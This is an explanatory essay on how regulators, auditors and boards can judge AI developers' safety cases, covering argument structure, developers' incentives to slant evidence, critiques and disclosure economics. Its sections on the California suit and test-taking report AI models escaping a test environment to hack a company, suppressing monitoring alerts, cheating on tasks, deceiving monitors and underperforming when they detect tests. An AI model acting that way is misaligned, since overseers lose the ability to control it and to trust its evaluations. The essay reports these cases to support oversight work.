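# How regulators and auditors should read safety cases written by AI developers

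## What is a developer-written safety case, and who has to judge it?

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore installations write safety cases for their regulators. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been trying to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The company that builds a system normally writes its safety case and benefits if readers accept the conclusion. An overseer, meaning anyone outside the team that wrote the case who must judge it, therefore has to decide how much to trust an argument from an interested party.

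Two papers from 2024 established how the term is used for AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader definition from older industries, which also requires the author to say what "safe enough" means and under which conditions it holds. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate over safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

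### The parts, and an example

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. These usually form a tree. The root is a top-level claim that combines the objective (how safe) with the scope (in what use). The sub-claims below it together imply the top-level claim, and each branch ends in evidence such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any part of the tree, whether a claim, an item of evidence or a step between them.

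Suppose a developer wants to open a chatbot to anyone with a free account. The top-level claim is that the chatbot, offered this way with its present safeguards, has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. (This objective comes from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues; the test and scores below are fictional.) One sub-claim is that the model cannot give a person without laboratory training the help they would need to make a biological weapon; others deal with cyber-attacks and other routes to mass harm. The developer supports the biological sub-claim with a narrower one, that the model cannot work out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Experts the developer consulted say novices get stuck at this point, so the developer argues that a model that cannot help them there cannot enable them to make a weapon. The evidence is a test of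 100 such problems, of which the model solved 22. The experts had set the threshold for concern at 50.

One defeater is that the testers may have given the model each problem only once and without tools, and a patient user would get more out of it. This is a doubt about elicitation, the effort made to get a model to show its full ability in a test, and the developer can answer it by rerunning the test with more effort. Another is a doubt about the argument. If a novice can buy a ready-made component and skip the difficult step, a low score on that step proves little.

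A test of a hundred problems also cannot measure a probability as small as one in ten million. The safety case has to get from 22 out of 100 to that figure by argument, and a reader should examine that argument most closely. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case of this shape would be sound, even for near-term systems. Their sketch includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and better software around the model, and the developer must write a new case once those gains have used up the margin.

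The chatbot example is an inability argument, one of four types that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might do harm if left alone but claims that outside measures are strong enough to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. In a deference argument, which Clymer and colleagues reserve for much more powerful AI, the developer relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Inability is the easiest to check, since a tester can at least try to make the model do what the developer says it can't, but the argument stops being available as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expect developers of significantly more dangerous systems to argue from safeguards or from the model's disposition. A claim about disposition, meaning what a model would do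 when it could do otherwise, is much harder to test from outside.

### Why the developer carries the burden of proof

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies once showed that their equipment was safe by following specific design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as the alternative and later spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles. Regulators of nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemical installations and railways must approve a safety case before they grant a licence to build or operate. Aerospace companies use safety cases internally, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires one for every piece of equipment it buys.

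A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. A missing test therefore counts against the developer. Under a rulebook, the regulator instead has to know in advance which practices are adequate and write them down. Buhl and colleagues think rulebooks are a poor fit for frontier AI, because experts have little confidence about which precise actions reduce risk and rules soon go out of date. Developers have more information, money and expertise than regulators, so it is efficient to make them find and defend adequate practices.

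The developer writes the case because it knows more than the regulator, but the regulator will struggle to check the case for the same reason. Buhl and colleagues accept that review depends on judgement and that inadequate cases will sometimes pass. Critics in the older industries go further and say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. There is little empirical evidence either way. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but many of them make a living by writing or reviewing them, so their opinion is weaker evidence than accident records would be.

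### Safety cases, system cards and risk reports

AI developers publish several kinds of document that look alike and may even contain the same test results.

| Document | What it covers | What the developer asserts in it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a company's frontier models | How the company will assess and limit risk |
| System card | One model, or a few, at release | What the company tested, what it found and which safeguards it applied |
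| Risk report | One model or many, at a given date | How much risk the models pose |
| Safety case | One system in one stated use | That the risk is acceptable, and why |

Only a safety case would require the fictional developer to explain why the score of 22 out of 100 is low enough. In a system card, the developer could simply report the score. A risk report would have to say how much danger remains, but it could acknowledge that a good deal does without justifying it.

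The boundary between the last two is blurred in practice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its February 2026 report as an evaluation of how much catastrophic risk its systems pose. The report's successor, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, is structured much like a safety case. The part on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an inability argument. Claim 3, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, is a trustworthiness argument, and claim 5, that much of the remaining harm is likely to be mitigated, is a control argument. In a section on limitations, Anthropic concedes points that are in effect defeaters, including that models may recognise tests as tests more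 often than the company believes.

The report's argument ends in a rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low in August, up from very low in February. An overseer who accepts that rating still has to decide whether the risk is low enough for the use in question, and that last step would turn the report into a safety case.

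### What the developers have published or promised

Anthropic has the longest series. It wrote a pilot risk report covering the summer of 2025, then a sabotage risk report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and then the two company-wide reports of 2026. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy as promising an "affirmative case" that it had brought risks from misaligned models down to acceptable levels. According to the same comparison, Google DeepMind sends a response plan to its internal safety councils when a model reaches an alert threshold. Such a plan sets out what the company will do about a risk, which is less than an argument that the risk is acceptable.

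OpenAI adopted the term later and under pressure. On 28 September 2026, in the same week that it cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over misaligned behaviour, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards or penalises the result. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each level of capability brings new and unforeseen complexity. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. They apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How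 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and do not address later decisions to use a model inside the company or to release it.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the main items. The technical ones include measuring alignment, containing the model and monitoring it. On the operational side, staff write down dissents in advance, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run, and the company keeps the ability to pause it and roll it back. Mowshowitz thinks that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The definition in Buhl and colleagues supports the second point. It excludes checklists of good practice, because a company can follow every practice on a list without showing that the result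 is safe. So far, OpenAI has mostly described material that someone could use to build that argument.

By 18 November, OpenAI had written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases as a new process, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release.

### Who reads the document, and for which decision

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker then acts on it. The reviewer and the decision-maker may be the same body, as with a licensing regulator.

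The first decision-makers are the company's own senior managers and directors, who must choose whether to start or continue a training run and whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Board members are legally insiders, but they lack firsthand knowledge of the evidence, so they depend on the people who wrote the safety case almost as much as a regulator does.

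Auditors and other outside assessors have a narrower task. They give an opinion on whether the evidence supports the claims, and others act on that opinion. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for work that the company says will complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place a team of six in OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. The first is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.

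Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to build expertise. Their staff must decide which of a developer's claims to test themselves and what to advise ministers. In older industries, regulators decide whether a plant may open. For AI, Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could receive safety cases only for information, use them to check that a developer is meeting a duty to manage risk, or judge after an accident whether the developer was negligent. Some legal duties already exist. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

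The remaining readers are the public, including customers, independent researchers and legislators. They have only the published text to help them decide whether to rely on a product and whether to press for more disclosure or new law.

### What the author knows and the reader does not

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they know it earlier. Buhl and colleagues add that some of developers' know-how is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. A developer that writes a safety case has chosen the tests, seen all the results, and knows which tests it considered but never ran.

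A serious reviewer has to ask for material that the public version of a safety case leaves out. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of part of Anthropic's February report, included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding text, but ordinary readers still lack evidence that the reviewer had. Anthropic says it redacts text that would help people misuse its models, or that would expose commercial secrets without a matching public benefit.

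A count of incidents is of little use to a reader who does not know where the developer looked. Members of the US Congress faced this problem in August 2026, when they questioned Anthropic about three security incidents involving its models. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test those runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no further incidents.

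Sometimes the missing fact concerns a safeguard on which the whole argument depends. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's own August report, says that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were not running on its contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but outsiders learned of it when the company chose to tell them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was moderately reassured by the August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Any reader without inside access has to make a similar assumption.

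Knowledge is uneven within the company too. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tell OpenAI's oversight bodies that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". All three had just lost their jobs at OpenAI and were contesting their dismissal, so this is one side of a dispute. But Wang had co-led the safety cases program, and few would doubt that staff close to the tests learn of trouble before the board does.

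### From evidence to confidence

An overseer in this position needs a way to say how far a reported result should move an opinion. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, supplies one:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the reported evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an overseer starts at even odds that the chatbot lacks the dangerous skill, and judges the reported score nine times as probable if it lacks the skill as if it has it, the overseer ends at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence that it lacks the skill. Because the developer reports the evidence, the ratio has to account for how the developer came to run this test and publish this score, as well as for how good the test is.

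## Why might a developer slant its safety case, and how?

A developer can make a system look safer than it is by lying, but its staff can also do so while believing everything they write. An overseer has to allow for both, because measures that deter lies do little to prevent honest error.

### Three sources of slant

Suppose the fictional chatbot would solve 61 of the 100 laboratory problems with better tools, but the safety case reports only its score of 22.

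The managers may have seen the 61 and left it out because it would have delayed the release. Leaving it out for that reason would be deliberate strategy. Developers do this in response to incentives, so an overseer can reduce it by making hidden results easier to find and penalizing concealment more heavily.

Alternatively, the team saw the 61 and sincerely decided that the run was faulty, perhaps because the grader was too lenient. If the score had been 16, nobody would have checked the grader. This is motivated reasoning, in which people's judgement drifts towards the conclusion they would like to reach. Penalties for lying have little effect on people who don't think they are lying. Setting tests and thresholds before the results arrive helps more, as does giving the decision to someone who gains nothing from the release.

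Alternatively, nobody may ever have run the test with better tools. The company had asked the author to argue that the chatbot was safe, and the author looked for evidence that it was. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to search for and interpret information in a way that supports what one already believes. It doesn't require a personal stake, so a contractor on a fixed fee could make the same mistake. The usual remedy is to have someone else argue the opposite.

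*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who write about their own systems may try to demonstrate safety as best they can instead of assessing it impartially. As a remedy, it recommends opponents who look for gaps, and argues that the two sides' biases should cancel out or at least substantially correct each other. That seems right for errors in the argument, but an opponent who never learns of the 61 can't correct for its absence.

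The three sources mix in practice. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the risks of a particle collider, discusses the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The investigators reported that mission managers on a tight schedule tended to draw conclusions that minimised the risk of delaying later launches. The article treats this as confirmation bias, but the schedule pressure makes it look at least as much like motivated reasoning.

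### What a developer gains and what it risks

A favourable safety case lets a developer release on time, earn revenue and keep up with its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at AI companies probably prioritise short-term revenue growth too heavily over long-term safety. It adds that many of these companies were startups running at enormous losses, which makes a delay harder to withstand.

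These pressures also affect assessors. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor who must decide whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor works for the head of engineering, who gets a huge bonus if the sign-off comes on time and has promised to fire anyone who withholds it. Koopman thinks it wise to assume that outcomes will eventually follow incentives, whatever people intend.

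A developer also has reasons to be accurate, so incentives alone do not justify the stronger claim in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that self-evaluation by developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". A company that misleads a regulator will need that regulator's trust for its next model. Customers may leave after an accident. Staff who care about safety can refuse to sign a document, resign, or speak publicly, as the three dismissed OpenAI researchers did, although they can only object to what they have seen.

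Political pressure can have the same effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets OpenAI's announcement of its outside assessors as an admission that politics had forced it to act. OpenAI wrote, more mildly, that the work would "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

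A developer may even gain by exaggerating a danger. Investors and customers pay for capable models, and a warning that a model is unusually good at finding security flaws also advertises the model. So a company might overstate both what its model can do and how well its safeguards work. An overseer should ask how the developer would want to slant each claim, rather than assume that the whole document is slanted in one direction.

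### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability is the strongest incentive against slanting a safety case, and California is now testing it in court. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

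The suit bears on safety cases because it claims that OpenAI misled the public. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that the company's promises about safety were deceptive, and that it was actually developing models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour since the incident, and had published technical and independent reports.

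IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on these allegations. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites, each defendant would pay $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. Surrendering profits could cost far more.

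OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyber-attacks. The complaint also uses OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Liability therefore discourages a developer from misleading anyone, but also from writing bad news down.

### Leveson's criticism

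Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people were then proposing safety cases as the answer to such disasters. After reading what she could find about them, Leveson opposed their use as a regulatory regime in the United States. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. On that definition, whoever writes a safety case knows the conclusion before collecting any evidence.

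Leveson's own summary in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, puts confirmation bias first among her objections. She says that it leads to incorrect safety cases, and that most of the published ones she had seen were incorrect. She adds that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. A reviewer who reads a well-organised argument for safety starts out from its assumptions and has to make an effort to imagine what is missing. Without some way to combat the bias, Leveson expects safety cases to work less well than detailed rules based on past accidents. (A later section deals with the remedy she proposes.)

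People who promote safety cases concede much of this. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for writing them, calls confirmation bias a natural concern because "we are engaged in building a case to support the system". It considers competent outside reviewers a good defence, but says they usually come in only periodically and mostly near the end. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, but they consider this one credible.

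Other practitioners doubt that the format is to blame. Ladkin writes in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that he knows companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, which rely on set procedures, and to regulators that require safety cases. He sees no systematic difference in how assessors approach the two. White (2014), who has written several safety cases, accepts in the same discussion that an author sets out to argue that the system is safe, but questions whether that is confirmation bias.

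Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, grants that the bias matters and says that is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely on regulators to challenge safety cases rigorously. He helped to build both regimes, so he knows them well and has a stake in their reputation. Rigorous challenge also requires enough staff. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 people auditing 105 offshore installations, whereas the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. A government with few people who can challenge an AI developer's argument is closer to the American position.

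Leveson also came to believe that some American companies wanted safety cases in order to escape strict procedures and save money. She formed this impression from conversations with government employees, company lawyers and engineers who contacted her after the paper appeared. Wilkinson replies that the North Sea requirement for safety cases came out of a public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, and that companies did not find it cheap or easy to meet.

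### Would a risk report be less slanted?

If the problem is that people are asked to argue for safety, an overseer could instead ask them how dangerous the system is. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who reviewed the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft, recalls that its safety case missed obvious risks and that "prior assumptions of safety" were among the regime's failings. His review recommended calling safety cases "Risk Cases".

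The same proposal has come up for AI. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgement by making them think in terms of why a model is safe. A reader replied that the new label would not have a huge effect, because researchers who avoid writing about extreme dangers in a safety case have no stronger incentive to write about them in a risk report.

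Both have a point, because they are talking about different sources of slant. A neutral question may well reduce confirmation bias. But it doesn't change the pressure from release dates, revenue and rivals, so it should do little about deliberate strategy and perhaps not much about motivated reasoning. A developer that wants to reassure readers can report that a risk is low as easily as it can argue that the risk is acceptable.

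A risk report makes bad news easier to publish. Anthropic could raise its misalignment rating in August without withdrawing a claim that its models were safe enough. But it also means nobody has to justify the higher risk.

An overseer could ask for a hazard analysis first and then a safety case that draws on it. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes building the safety argument on hazard analyses that engineers have already carried out, some of them during design. The evidence then comes from people who were trying to find hazards rather than show that the system is safe. This division of labour is sensible, but somebody still decides which hazards to analyse.

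Nobody seems to have measured how much the wording of the task matters. In reply to Leveson, Andrew Rae of the University of York suggested testing whether one can "prime" a reviewer to believe that a system is probably safe, and how that changes the review. An overseer could test authors the same way by giving two teams the same test results, asking one for a safety case and the other for a risk report, and comparing the dangers each team mentions.

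### Where slant enters the document

Whatever its source, slant has to enter through particular choices. The table uses the fictional chatbot throughout.

| Point of entry | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Scope and definition of harm | Count only events that kill 1,000 people or more, so that an attack that kills 200 falls outside the case |
| Choice of tests | Test laboratory troubleshooting, where the model is weak, but not the search for ready-made components, where it is strong |
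| Weak elicitation | Give the model one attempt at each problem and no tools |
| Repeated testing | Run the test several times and report the lowest score |
| Excluded runs | Look for faults only in the runs where the model did well, and discard those |
| Late thresholds | Choose 50 as the level for concern after seeing the score of 22 |
| Wording | Write that the model gives "no meaningful help" without saying what would be meaningful |
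| Omission | Leave out a small trial in which novices did better with the chatbot than without it |
| Redaction | Black out the test problems as hazardous, so that outsiders cannot judge how hard they were |

A narrow scope may be the easiest slant to overlook, because everything within it can be accurate. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a safety case that covered only the public release of the models involved would not have addressed it, however good its evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can do harm even if the developer never offers it to outside users.

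A developer can slant its safety case without reporting a false number by repeating a test and publishing only the lowest score. Suppose the model really solves 55% of such problems, which is above the threshold of 50%. It will still score below 50% on a set of 100 problems about 13% of the time, by luck. If the developer tries five fresh sets, it has a roughly even chance of getting at least one score below the threshold.

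Excluding results can also mislead readers, even if each exclusion is reasonable. Suppose a model is recorded as solving 30 of 100 problems. The team checks those 30 for answers the model might have memorised in training and reclassifies eight as unsolved, which leaves 22. Nobody checks the 70 failures for broken software or a grader that rejected correct answers. The team has corrected real errors, but only those that made the model look more dangerous.

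Meeting a threshold is evidence of safety only if the developer could have failed to meet it. A score of 22 is reassuring if the experts chose a maximum of 50 in advance, but it is almost no evidence of safety if they first suggested 20 and raised the figure after seeing the score.

A developer can combine selective wording with omission. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safe because it discloses information or meets formal metrics that do little for actual safety. A long list of passed tests can create this appearance even if none of them addresses the main danger. Redaction is harder to judge because developers often have innocent reasons for it.

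Outside assessment does not remove all these opportunities to slant a safety case. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information. They add that readers of public material can rarely tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

A model can also score below its true ability without the developer causing it, for example because it detects that it is being tested and underperforms. An honest developer may then report a misleading result, so an overseer has to deal with this problem separately from the developer's bias.

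### Fallacies in the argument

Some slant shows up as bad reasoning that a reader can look for. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers mark faulty reasoning in all or parts of three real safety cases. The reviewers found 29 fallacies in the case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, 14 in a preliminary study for a Europe-wide air traffic system, and 2 in the case for a Swiss radioactive waste store.

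The numbers are rough. The team chose three documents that non-experts could follow, and two of them were preliminary. In the vertical separation case, only four of the 29 fallacies appeared on both reviewers' lists, partly because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring mistake, which was to offer evidence that did not support the claim. For example, the case cited four statements as evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them said only that someone had specified parts of the training.

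Greenwell and colleagues then combined five general lists of fallacies into a single list of 33 for safety arguments. They sorted these into eight groups: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence and linguistic fallacies. A reviewer can identify the kind of argument they are reading and check only the groups that apply to it.

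Several of these fallacies apply directly to AI. "We have seen no evidence that the model hides its abilities" is an argument from ignorance, unless the developer also describes a search thorough enough to have found such evidence. Concluding that a chatbot is safe because each conversation is safe is fallacious composition, since a user can spread a dangerous question over several accounts. Inferring a risk of one in ten million directly from the 100 test problems would be pseudo-precision.

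The taxonomy helps less with the slant that matters most here. Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful deception. They also left out wishful thinking, where someone asserts a claim because they want it to be true or have an interest in it, because they thought it very unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument. A reader who has only the text can spot a vague term or a circular argument, but may not be able to tell that the developer ran five tests and published the lowest score, since every step of the written argument may be sound.

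## What can a reader infer when the author chooses the evidence?

A reader who can't see the unpublished tests still knows that the developer chose what to publish, and can guess what it wanted readers to believe. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a rational reader can learn in this position, and their answers range from everything the author knows to nothing. The answer depends largely on whether the reader can check what the author reports, whether the reader knows what evidence exists, and whether the author had to choose the test before seeing the result.

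In these models the author leaves results out on purpose, but much of the reasoning also applies to honest mistakes. What an overseer can infer from an omission depends on which results tend to go missing, whatever the motive. If a sincere team finds reasons to discard alarming scores more often than reassuring ones, a missing score is a bad sign, just as it would be if managers had hidden it.

### When silence counts as bad news

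Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so they would catch a lie, but the seller may be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller expects buyers to reason this way, so it states the true number.

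The same reasoning works for test results. Suppose many developers each hold a result that shows how safe their system is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If they all kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so every developer with a result above 0.5 would do better to publish. Readers would then infer that the developers still silent had results below 0.5, averaging 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer with a result above 0 has a reason to publish.

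*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a general proof that no author gains from being vague, and mentions a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as one application. Any author can secure at least the true value of its product by revealing everything. If some authors got more than that by being vague, readers would be overestimating value on average, which rational readers do not do.

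When a result certainly exists and is easy to check, an overseer can assume the worst about whatever the developer leaves out. Suppose a safety case says that the chatbot solved "fewer than half" of the 100 laboratory problems. The overseer should read this as 49, the most dangerous score that phrase allows, because a developer with a score of 22 would have reported it. If the developer is known to have also run the test with tools but reports only the score without them, the overseer should assume that the score with tools was as bad as it could be.

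Grossman applies this argument only to claims that can be checked easily, such as a diamond's weight. A patient might need years of medical training to understand a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, and the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check at all. Much of a safety case is more like the doctor's claims. When buyers can't check quality, Grossman suggests that a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown, which buyers can observe. A warranty helps little with catastrophic risk, because a developer cannot credibly promise to compensate for an event that kills 1,000 people, and any payment would come only after the harm.

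Milgrom points out that his model makes a stronger assumption, that the reader can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The congressional office that wrote to Anthropic about its security incidents wanted the company to affirm something very similar, that there had been no others. Such an affirmation is useful because others can hold the company to it later, but it doesn't let the reader check whether it is true.

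Milgrom also considers a reader who has time to take in only some of the results, and finds that the author reports the most favourable ones. A rational reader therefore assumes that no omitted result is better than the weakest reported one. Suppose a developer has results from 40 comparable tests, scored from 0 to 100 with 100 the safest, and presents ten of them, the lowest at 70. The overseer should assume that the other 30 scored 70 or below. This requires knowing that there were 40 tests, and developers often leave that number out.

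These inferences require readers to agree on which results are good news. Milgrom calls one result more favourable than another if it leads to a more favourable opinion whatever the reader believed beforehand. If the only possibilities are safe and unsafe, the more favourable result is the one with the higher likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe. Tests of AI models can fail this condition. A score of 22 is normally more reassuring than 61. But if comparable models score about 20, a score of 2 may be less reassuring than 22, because it suggests that the model recognised the test and held back. A developer that published its lowest score would then give readers a reason for suspicion, perhaps without realising it.

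### Silence that might be innocent

Company managers do not publish everything they know. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why they withhold even information whose release would not hurt the business, such as annual earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has no news.

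In the simplest version, the system's safety lies on the same scale as before, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. With probability *p*, the developer has a test result that reveals the system's safety exactly, and otherwise it has no result. The developer can publish or hide a result, but it can't prove that it has none. Let *t* be the safety that readers infer from silence. The developer publishes any result above *t* and hides any below it.

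Silence then has two possible causes. With probability 1 − *p* there was no result, and the system's expected safety is 0.5. With probability *pt* there was a result below *t*, and the expected safety is *t*/2. Readers who understand this take the weighted average of the two:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

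By the same algebra, the developer says nothing with probability √(1 − *p*), and it is withholding a result in a fraction 1 − √(1 − *p*) of those cases.

| Chance that a result exists | Safety inferred from silence | How often the developer is silent | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | never | not applicable |

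When readers think there is a 50% chance that a result exists, silence does the developer little harm, because readers lower their estimate only from 0.5 to 0.41. At 100%, the apple-seller's logic applies again and the developer discloses every result. But even when readers are 99% sure that a result exists, a developer whose result is 0.05 does better to hide it.

An overseer who finds a gap in a safety case should first estimate how likely it is that the developer has the missing result. If the company's own policy requires the test, the developer almost certainly has it. If the test is new and expensive, silence is much weaker evidence of a bad result. If the overseer can raise the estimate from 50% to 90%, for instance by asking staff which tests they ran, that nearly halves how much the developer benefits from silence.

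Readers' beliefs are right on average in this model, so hiding bad results does not make developers as a group look safer than they are. It does hurt developers that have no result, because readers can't distinguish them from those hiding a bad one. When each developer has a 90% chance of having a result, readers rate those without one at 0.24, although their systems average 0.5. An honest developer therefore has its own reason to let outsiders confirm which tests it has run.

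*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) adds a way to detect concealment after the fact. If investors learn bad news independently and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers had probably held that information all along. Suppose a developer has a result of 0.35 and readers rate a silent developer at 0.41, so it publishes nothing. An outside researcher then finds a serious flaw in a similar system, the rating for silence falls to 0.25, and the developer now gains by publishing its 0.35. But an AI developer may also have run a new test in response to the news, which would be proper, so the overseer should ask for the date of the test as well as the date of publication.

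In the model, the chance that a result exists is fixed, but an AI developer can lower it by not running the test. A company that expects an alarming score may prefer not to know, and can then truthfully say it has seen no evidence of danger. An overseer should treat an easy, obvious test that nobody ran almost like a hidden result.

Dye also sets aside proprietary information, meaning information whose release could change the firm's future earnings. An AI developer can have good reason to withhold even a good result if releasing it would reveal commercial secrets or hazardous details. A blacked-out laboratory protocol should therefore count less against the developer than a missing overall score, because the score would be of little use to a rival or a terrorist.

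### Statements nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of unverifiable statements in 1982. Economists call these statements cheap talk, because the sender can make a false one as easily as a true one. In the laboratory experiment that Frechette (2017) presents, the sender decides what to say after learning the truth, under both cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. The two differ only in whether the sender can lie.

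Suppose the developer knows how safe the system is on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants readers to overestimate it by 0.1. Perhaps it wants an early release but doesn't want customers to rely on the system for everything. If readers believed its exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and eventually readers could learn nothing about the system's safety from the figures.

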